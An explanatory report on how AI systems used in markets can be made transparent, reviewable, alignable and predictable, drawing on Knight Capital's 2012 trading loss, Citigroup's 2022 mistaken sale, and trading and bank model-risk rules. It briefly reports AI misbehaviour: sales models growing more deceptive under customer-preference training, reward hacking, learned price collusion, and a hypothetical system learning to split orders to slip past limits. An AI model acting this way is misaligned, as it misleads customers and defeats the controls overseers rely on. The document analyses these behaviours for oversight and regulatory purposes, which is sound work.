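# Transparency, reviewability and predictability of AI systems deployed in markets

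## What transparency, reviewability, alignability and predictability mean

Firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to trade shares, decide on loans, set prices, answer customers and bargain. An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or actions. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes several steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a payment account, without a person approving each step. The developer is the organisation that builds the system or its underlying model. The deployer, often a different firm, is the organisation that uses the system in a market. Both software and employees act for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests they are supposed to serve.

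Four properties affect whether a deployer can answer for an AI system it uses in a market. Transparency means that a particular audience can get the information it needs about the system. Reviewability means that the people responsible keep enough technical and organisational records for someone else to reconstruct a decision and judge it. Alignability is how far a deployer can get the system to pursue the organisation's goals, including unstated ones. Predictability is how well one can say in advance what the system will do and how that will affect the market.

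Suppose an online shop that sells kettles, fans and portable generators rents pricing software from a developer. Every night the software reads rivals' prices and the shop's stock and past sales, then posts new prices by morning.

A shop's pricing software can have one of these four properties and lack another. If the developer publishes all the code and every number in the trained model, the software is about as transparent as software gets. Still, nobody may be able to predict what a fan will cost on the first hot day of June, because the price depends on millions of learned numbers that no reader can work through. A rule that sets the price one per cent below the cheapest rival's is easy to predict. But if the shop overwrites the rivals' prices each night, it can't review a customer's complaint about last Tuesday's price, because the data behind that price is gone. Good records don't make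 a system alignable. The shop might have a complete record of the night its software tripled the price of generators during a power cut, which the owner would never have approved. Software can also do what the owner wants for years without being transparent to customers or regulators, who may know nothing about it.

### Transparency depends on the audience

Transparency appears in official documents more often than almost any other principle. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and complain that the definitions are vague and differ from one another. Their paper explains a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, under which information counts towards transparency only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person receiving it.

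The draft has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five kinds of recipient: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level is a yes-or-no test of whether the system demonstrably has some feature. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed product already offers, while the draft sets some of the higher levels beyond what engineers could build at the time. A product can score well for investigators and badly for its users, a difference that one overall score would hide.

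The shop owner needs to know which inputs the software uses, what it is designed to maximise, where it failed in tests and what changes when the developer updates it. The developer holds most of this information, so a deployer can be unaware of how its own prices are set. A customer needs to know only that software set the price, whether it used personal data, and a short reason for the price that the customer could dispute. A regulator may need test results, the origin of the training data and perhaps the source code, so that it can repeat the validation. In validation, people independent of the model's builders test whether it is fit for its intended use. The public needs to understand broadly how such pricing works in order to debate whether to allow it.

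Disclosing everything to everyone would serve these audiences badly. Source code is useless to most customers, and publishing a pricing rule lets rivals undercut it by a cent or manipulate it. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO, 2025) also distinguishes between audiences, setting out types of information about AI systems and relating them to the objectives of different stakeholders.

### Reviewability and the record of a decision

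If a regulator asks in October why a kettle cost 80 dollars in March, openness will not provide an answer unless someone kept the records from March.

Courts have long worked with such files in administrative law, the law that governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure, weighed the relevant matters and left out the irrelevant ones, rather than whether it would have decided the same way. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh applied this approach to automated decisions in 2021. They treat an automated decision as a process that involves people as well as software, and that starts well before the decision and continues after it. They divide the process into stages, from commissioning to consequences, and identify the records a reviewer would need from each.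 The shop's file might look like this.

| Stage | What a reviewer may ask | Records the shop would need |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why automate pricing, and who agreed to it? | The owner's statement of the problem, the assessment of risks, the contract with the developer |
| Building the model | Did the model suit this shop? | Source and cleaning of the sales data, training choices, test results, known weak spots |
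| Making decisions | Why this price on this night? | Inputs, model version, price posted, any change by staff and the instructions staff had |
| Consequences | Whom did the price affect, and did anyone act on it? | Sales, complaints, refunds, corrections |

Part of this is a log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of a system's inputs, actions and outputs. For AI agents, researchers have proposed activity logs together with identifiers that link each action to a particular agent. But much of the table is ordinary paperwork that a log would not capture.

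That is also why the paper argues that explaining the model is not enough. An explanation of the kettle price might accurately attribute most of the rise to a rival's increase, yet leave out that a manager had switched off the price ceiling on Friday, that the sales data covered only winter, or that nobody had read the complaints since January. Regulators need those facts to oversee the process or judge whether it was lawful. They also need to look at decisions in bulk, because the pattern of prices across neighbourhoods may be indefensible even when each price is defensible alone.

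The framework only requires a firm to record what suits the context. This is a problem because the deployer, which is the party under review, largely decides what suits the context.

### Alignability and the economics of delegation

The shop's owner wants profit, which is easy to count each night. The owner also wants customers to come back, no trouble with the law, and no newspaper story about generators in a power cut, all of which are harder to count.

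Economists have studied this problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why many workers draw a fixed wage even where good measures of their results exist, when theory implied that employers should tie pay to those results. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach what is on the test. Similarly, piece rates raise the volume of output but can lower its quality.

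An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can go in their model. A shop assistant is content to work eight hours for a fixed wage, and working *t* hours causes discomfort equivalent to (*t* − 8)² dollars. The assistant divides the time between selling, which the till measures, and giving honest advice, which nothing measures. The day's work is worth 50 × √(selling hours × advice hours) dollars to the shop, so it is worth nothing if the assistant gives no advice. On a fixed wage, the assistant doesn't mind how the hours are divided and follows the owner's instruction to spend four on each, which is worth 200 dollars to the shop.

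Now the owner adds a bonus of 4 dollars for each hour of selling. Advice earns the assistant nothing, so the assistant spends all the time selling and stays until one more hour would cost as much as the bonus pays, which happens at ten hours, where 2(*t* − 8) = 4. The assistant works two hours longer than before, but the value to the shop is 50 × √(10 × 0), which is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and effort moves freely between tasks, the best contract has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

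Where the tasks compete less directly, the best bonus shrinks instead of vanishing. If the till measures selling without error and the assistant does some of both tasks, their formula comes down to

bonus = value of selling − (value of advice × *k*)

The values of selling and advice are what one more hour of each is worth to the shop, and *k* is how strongly selling crowds out advice. If selling is worth 10 dollars, advice is worth 6 dollars and *k* is one half, the best bonus is 7 dollars. If advice is worth 20 dollars instead, the best bonus is zero. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or forbid some conduct, as the shop does with a ceiling on the price of generators.

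The analogy needs some care because software doesn't tire or have a working day to divide between tasks. But one price affects both tonight's profit and next year's goodwill. If goodwill is missing from the objective, a search for the highest profit will give up any amount of it for an extra cent. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI along these lines. It also points out that the structure of the performance measure is unusually open to inspection, which is an advantage over the workplace.

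*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) produced something like the effect in an experiment. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods. Simulated customers, played by another model in 20 personas, chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the two models on the winning pitches. When the training also included predicting the customers' comments, Llama won about 56 per cent of contests against its untrained version, and human readers preferred its pitches at about the same rate. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, a relative increase of 14 per cent, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

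In absolute terms, that is about one extra misleading pitch in 300. The pattern is also uneven. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent under a training method that hardly improved its sales, which fits poorly with the idea that honesty fell in exchange for higher sales. In a parallel test with social media posts, Llama's disinformation fell. The experiment supports a tendency, with exceptions, but doesn't show that gains in performance come with a fixed loss of honesty.

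*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that nobody manages to write down all the goals even for human workers. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and some things that matter can't be described or verified. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. An AI system's objective has gaps for much the same reasons, and the paper calls its misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

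Human contracts work because social norms and institutions fill the gaps in them. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person hired on the same terms will walk around the vase, because the person reads into the contract an unwritten term about breakages, which courts, employers and embarrassment back up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to work out what a community would penalise, and to weigh that when choosing what to do. They also suggest rewarding a system for broader results. The shop could score its software on return visits and complaints as well as profit, though each added measure would have gaps of its own.

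They argue that an AI system can work against its principal much as a self-interested employee would, even if its only goal is the one its designer gave it. The goal the designer wrote down can differ from the one the designer had in mind, and the system may pursue the written one.

The vase example is somewhat dated, because language models have absorbed a vast amount of human writing about what people mind. That doesn't mean a deployer can rely on how such a model fills gaps in its instructions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) stresses that even when an AI agent is clearly optimising something, its makers can't be sure what. It cites a model that researchers had trained only to put security holes into code, but which also suggested hiring an assassin to a user with marital troubles. A shop that fine-tunes a model for sales may also change how the model handles unrelated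 matters.

### Predictability of behaviour and predictability of effect

Predictability of behaviour is how well one can say in advance what a system will do and when it will fail. It differs from reliability, because a system can fail often but predictably. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One does worse as roads get more winding, another as fog thickens. Two others fail in no pattern that a simple formula can capture. A passenger can use the first pair safely by avoiding winding roads or fog, but has no such precaution to take with the second pair, even if each crash can be explained afterwards.

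Similarly, if pricing software makes errors only on goods that no rival sells, its owner can price those goods by hand, but if errors occur at the same rate at random, the owner has to check every price. Researchers have since measured this kind of consistency in AI agents.

Predictability of effect is how well one can predict what happens in the market once others respond. A case from 2011 shows how it differs from predictability of behaviour. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed two new copies of an out-of-print book on fruit flies listed on Amazon for well over a million dollars each, and he tracked their prices daily. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) worked out that one seller's software set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the other's. A few hours later, the other seller's software raised its price to 1.270589 times that new price.

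Each rule makes sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper. The second, Eisen guessed, had no copy and would have to buy one from the first if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Either rule gives a fixed price if the rival's price is fixed. Together, the two rules multiplied prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) each day, a rise of nearly 27 per cent. At that rate a 100-dollar book passes 23 million dollars in 52 days. The behaviour was highly predictable, and Eisen could forecast both prices to five significant digits. But it depended on both sellers' rules, so a seller who tested its own software only against fixed prices would have found nothing wrong. The spiral ended when one price dropped to 106.23 dollars, presumably because someone had noticed.

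Economists worried about this kind of feedback long before pricing software existed. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it forecasts and so undermines itself. Franco Modigliani and others replied in the 1950s that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the reaction. Suppose a forecaster announces a kettle price of *p* dollars, and sellers respond so that the actual price is 60 − *p*/2 dollars. Announcing $30 leads to a price of $45, and announcing $50 leads to $35, but announcing $40 leads to $40, so that forecast comes true. The general argument requires a continuous response, because a sudden jump could skip the point where the forecast and the outcome match.

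The reply is sound but of little help to a shop, because the forecaster has to know or learn how everyone responds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions of this sort efficiently, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable. If sellers respond to a forecast of high prices by raising theirs, the forecast is accurate but bad for buyers. The feedback also affects later versions of the software. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model changes the environment that supplies the next version's data, so a shop's next model will learn from the customers whom the last one didn't drive away.

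The effects of an AI system in a market are hard to foresee, partly because other participants adapt. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate, independently learning pricing programs settled on prices above the competitive level. There is also real-world evidence of this from German petrol stations after 2017. One suggested cause is that the programs stop trying alternatives too early. In simulations, forcing them to explore more brought prices back down.

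Firms also choose their software partly based on what others use, and a program that does well against one mix of rivals may do badly against another, so last year's test results may not predict this year's performance. Firms that copy each other's choice of software can also end up making the same mistakes. If one shop overprices kettles, its customers can go next door, but if every shop on the street rents the same model, they will find kettles overpriced there too. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent produce errors that don't average out. They point to the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which about a trillion dollars of share value disappeared in about 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

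Better testing of each system therefore has limits. In a simulation in *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rules, though the paper accepts that existing rules should stay wherever certifying the agents is enough. Even disclosure can have unintended effects. *Diagon* (2026) reports on a test market in which AI agents traded work with one another. When agents could see a trading partner's model family, trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected.

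## Knight Capital's automated trading loss in 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

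The software followed fixed rules that programmers had written, and it did not learn from data. Each rule was predictable, but nobody at Knight knew which rules were running on the morning of the loss.

### A retired function on the eighth server

The program at fault was an order router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

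The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code.

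Knight reused Power Peg's flag for the new code, which was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On the morning of 1 August, flagged orders therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

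Power Peg originally counted the shares that its child orders had bought or sold, and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent child orders for 100 shares each, the original function would have stopped after ten trades. The 2012 version had no working count and would have continued indefinitely. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

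Only 212 parent orders went through the faulty code, but they led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies by mistake. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

These trades moved share prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

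### The emails and the attempted repair

At about 8:01, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them to a group of staff by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally didn't read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the event.

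Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening in an internal account, the 33 Account. Their main monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, so staff had to remember the limits. It sent no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

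Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market, because Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In one attempted repair, they undid the latest change, often a sensible response to a sudden fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, it started the old Power Peg function on those servers too.

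### What a capital limit would have stopped

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. Its unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales, grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second to reach $6.65 billion.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the total positions in the 33 Account, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Trading probably started more slowly because only one server was faulty at first, but even at a twentieth of the average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about 16 seconds.

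Knight's final loss was about 7 per cent of its $6.65 billion in positions. At that ratio, stopping at $2 million in positions would have cost Knight about $140,000, and stopping at $100 million would have cost about $7 million. These figures are rough. Orders already on their way to an exchange can still trade after the router stops, so a good limit counts outstanding orders as well as completed trades. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. A very tight limit may also interrupt ordinary business on a busy day, but a limit could be well above $2 million and still far below the positions Knight built up.

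### The American rule that already applied

US law already required a limit of this kind. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including when they pass on customers' orders.

A broker's controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. This check must cover orders placed over a short period as well as single orders. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

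Knight had several controls on orders before they entered SMARS but too few on the orders it sent out. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have exposed the loop. Knight limited order prices to within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening. It also would not have stopped a large number of orders at ordinary prices.

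Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department led a review that found the firm compliant. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls left out whole trading groups, so staff had to correct it before they could evaluate anything.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm tightened controls on that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's market access rule, without noticing that the certificate did not say the firm's controls complied.

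The rule left each broker to design its own controls and be the first to judge them, and Knight judged its own badly. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. At its average rate of loss on 1 August, Knight lost that amount in about 70 seconds of trading. Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

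### The European standard, from testing to the kill switch

The European Commission later set more detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. UK supervisors also hold firms to it. It covers trading in which a computer algorithm decides details of an order such as its timing, price or quantity.

Before a firm releases a new or substantially updated trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm separately from its live systems, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. Under this standard, a second person would have reviewed Knight's new code. That review might not have caught the missed server, because the standard requires it before a change is made and Knight's technician made the mistake during installation.

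The firm must then limit the number of securities and exchanges the algorithm can trade on when it goes live, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. Knight also released its code in stages, but it divided the stages by server rather than by limits on trading. The exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August, so Knight learned little from several days of installation about how the servers would handle the new orders.

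Once trading starts, automatic checks must block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume and cap the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. To guard against loops, the system must also switch off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithm in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in five seconds, so a fast alert is useful only if someone acts on it quickly.

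Firms must also have a kill switch, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Cancelling orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because it does not reverse completed trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders. For this reason, the regulation also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market. Firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client so that staff know what to shut down. Unlike a pre-trade limit, which applies automatically, a kill switch works only if someone decides to use it.

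Every year the firm's risk managers must assess its algorithms and controls and write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale in May 2022

An error at Citigroup's London broker shows how such controls work in practice. The UK's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), traced the error minute by minute in a *Final Notice* (2024).

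On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the trader had entered an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares.

The trader did check the total, but a price feed was down, and the software used −1 in place of the missing index price. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

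A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were for soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. One of the soft-block warnings was for any basket worth more than $100 million, but it did not show the basket's value because of the missing price data. A final box showed that about $196 billion of sales remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

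| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

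By value, the blocks, rejections and suspensions held back about 94 per cent of the basket. The trading algorithm also helped by spreading sales over the day. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, about 24 times what the trader had intended. It lost $48 million, or roughly $3.5 million a minute, a third of Knight's rate. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. The FCA noted that the fall coincided with the sales but did not attribute all of it to them.

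The people watching the system did much worse than the automatic blocks. Because of staff leave, the usual monitoring team had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader typed the figure into the wrong field. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within seconds and escalated none of them. As prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out what was happening.

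A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), a parallel decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. The trader found the error at 9:07, after seeing the wrong position on a risk screen, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

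The FCA concluded that an additional hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but nobody had introduced one in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved beyond a set threshold. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed the change since.

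The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have shown what happened when a price missing from one system affected the next. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had also found weaknesses.

Hard limits worked where Citigroup had them, but some were missing and others were too loose. Within two weeks of the error, the firm began blocking baskets above $4 billion and cut the maximum for a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit is still high enough to let through a $3.5 billion basket, 60 times what the trader wanted to sell, though the other limits might catch parts of it.

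The Bank of England, the PRA's parent body, announced that the two regulators' fines totalled about £61.6 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

### What supervisors found and changed in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and the weaknesses were mostly in oversight and testing. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for a control, or compliance staff understood it poorly. Some yearly self-assessments omitted entire requirements, and some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not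 understand how the vendor had developed the algorithm.

The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two of the firms to give attestations, which are formal assurances of improvement. Ten trading firms are a small sample, and their results are weak evidence about banks. In November 2026 the FCA warned wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures had led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions, according to *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026).

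The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed pre-trade controls with national supervisors in 2024 to follow up on the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA responded with a *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is guidance and not a new law.

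Several of its points address what went wrong at Citigroup and Knight. A block that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block. To override a soft block, a trader should have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, and repeated soft warnings should also alert monitoring staff. When an algorithm splits up a parent order, the firm should compare the running total of child orders with the parent's size to catch loops. Power Peg had lost essentially this check in 2005.

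The briefing also covers systems that learn, which neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it specifically addresses. ESMA says that retraining a machine-learning component should prompt a firm to consider new tests, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. Under RTS 6, compliance staff should have a general understanding of a firm's algorithms, so ESMA argues that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm that rents its algorithm stays responsible for it and must be able to stop it without the vendor's consent.

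In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026), the FCA set out expectations for AI agents in financial services. It addressed them to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

Among the older controls, limits on order size carry over to learning systems better than testing does. A limit works the same way whether the order comes from a typing error, a forgotten function or a strategy that a model has learned. Any test that switched on Power Peg and let it fill an order would have exposed the missing count, and the result would have stayed valid until somebody changed the code. But a model that continues to learn after its test may behave differently the following week.

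Limits can also fail if a system gets around them. ESMA wants firms to prevent traders from splitting a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. A system trained to complete as many orders as possible might learn to do the same without anyone intending it, and a limit that checked each order separately would not stop it.

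## Bank credit models and the rules for reviewing and explaining them

A bank that uses a computer model to make lending decisions discovers the model's mistakes slowly. Knight's losses appeared within minutes, but a borrower who should have been refused a loan may keep up the payments for a year before stopping. By then the bank has lent to thousands of similar people. Position limits and kill switches do little about such errors, so US banks rely mainly on staff who test the model before it is used and keep checking it afterwards. Applicants the bank turns down also have a legal right to the reasons.

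A hypothetical bank with $50 billion in assets makes personal loans. Its model uses an application and a credit report to compute a score, which corresponds to an estimated chance that the borrower will default (stop paying) within two years. The bank lends to people who score 640 or more. Analysts fitted the scoring formula to the records of past borrowers instead of writing it by hand, which makes the model a simple AI system.

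### Testing the model inside the bank

American banks built this work around SR 11-7, guidance on "model risk management" that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had trusted complex models that underestimated how losses would move together, and too few independent people had questioned them. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which keeps most of the earlier vocabulary.

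Model risk is the potential for financial harm from using a model, including from decisions based on its output. Part of it is inherent risk, which comes from the model itself and rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the gaps in its data. For example, if analysts fit a loan model to borrowers from years of low unemployment, its estimates depend on conditions that would not hold in a recession.

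A model's materiality depends on how the bank uses it, as measured by exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which a bank can often measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and the agencies generally treat models that manage financial risk or help meet a regulatory requirement as riskier than other models. A model that decides $4 billion of loans is material. If the marketing team uses the same model to choose who receives a leaflet, its inherent risk is the same but its materiality is low, and the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes in its use.

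Materiality here depends mostly on how much money the bank could lose. A model that wrongly refuses 500 good applicants costs the bank some interest, which may be immaterial, but each applicant could be unable to buy a car or could lose the deposit on a flat.

Both the old and the new guidance centre on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. These reviewers need enough expertise to find flaws, enough independence to report them, and enough standing for the bank to act on their reports. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the volume of loans isn't independent. Standing is harder than independence to check from an organisation chart. Citigroup's trading controls still had weaknesses at the time of its mistaken sale in 2022, although its risk staff had already found them.

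Reviewers start with conceptual soundness, which is whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data suit its purpose. For the loan model, they might ask why the analysts chose two years as the period for default, or why they left out borrowers who repaid early. They also review the developers' tests, such as whether the model works on borrowers whose records the analysts held back and on borrowers from later years. When a complicated model has no theory that anyone can usefully assess, the agencies suggest interpretability measures, which estimate how inputs affect outputs, or a comparison with other models.

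Outcomes analysis compares the predictions with what happened. Two years after making 5,000 loans, the bank might see this.

| Score | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 or more | 2,000 | 40 | 43 |
| 680 to 739 | 2,000 | 100 | 104 |
| 640 to 679 | 1,000 | 100 | 131 |

If borrowers default independently of one another, the number of defaults in the bottom row typically varies by nine or ten through chance. The excess of 31 is more than three times that, so chance is a poor explanation for it, while the gaps in the other two rows are well within the normal range. The model still ranks borrowers in the right order but underestimates the default risk of those just above the cut-off.

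This table can't include repayment results for the people the bank refused, because the bank never learns whether they would have paid. If the model gives recent immigrants 600 when they deserve 680, and the bank refuses them, its repayment data won't show the mistake. Some lenders approve a few applicants below the cut-off to see whether they repay.

Monitoring continues these checks while the model is in use, and covers changes in customers, products and the economy as well as defaults. Two years is too long to wait for outcomes, so a bank might also track whether this month's applicants still resemble the people in the training data. When a model drifts, the bank can refit it, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment such as raising the cut-off to 660. Lenders have more time to do this than Zillow had in 2021, when its house-price forecasts failed in a changing market.

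The bank also needs an inventory of its models in development and in use, with enough detail to judge the risks of each model and of all of them together. If the mortgage and credit card models use the same outside credit score, an error in that score affects both, and a reviewer who looks at one model at a time could miss the connection.

Many banks buy models from vendors, who may keep the code and training data secret. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. Outcomes analysis is especially useful for these models because a bank can count defaults without the vendor's code. In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

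### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The law firm comparison in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) shows how much detail the agencies removed.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Methods applying statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods; "mathematical" is gone, as are simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
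| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters, not the organisation chart |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it has many complex models or an unusual business. The hypothetical bank, at $50 billion, is well above the size threshold.

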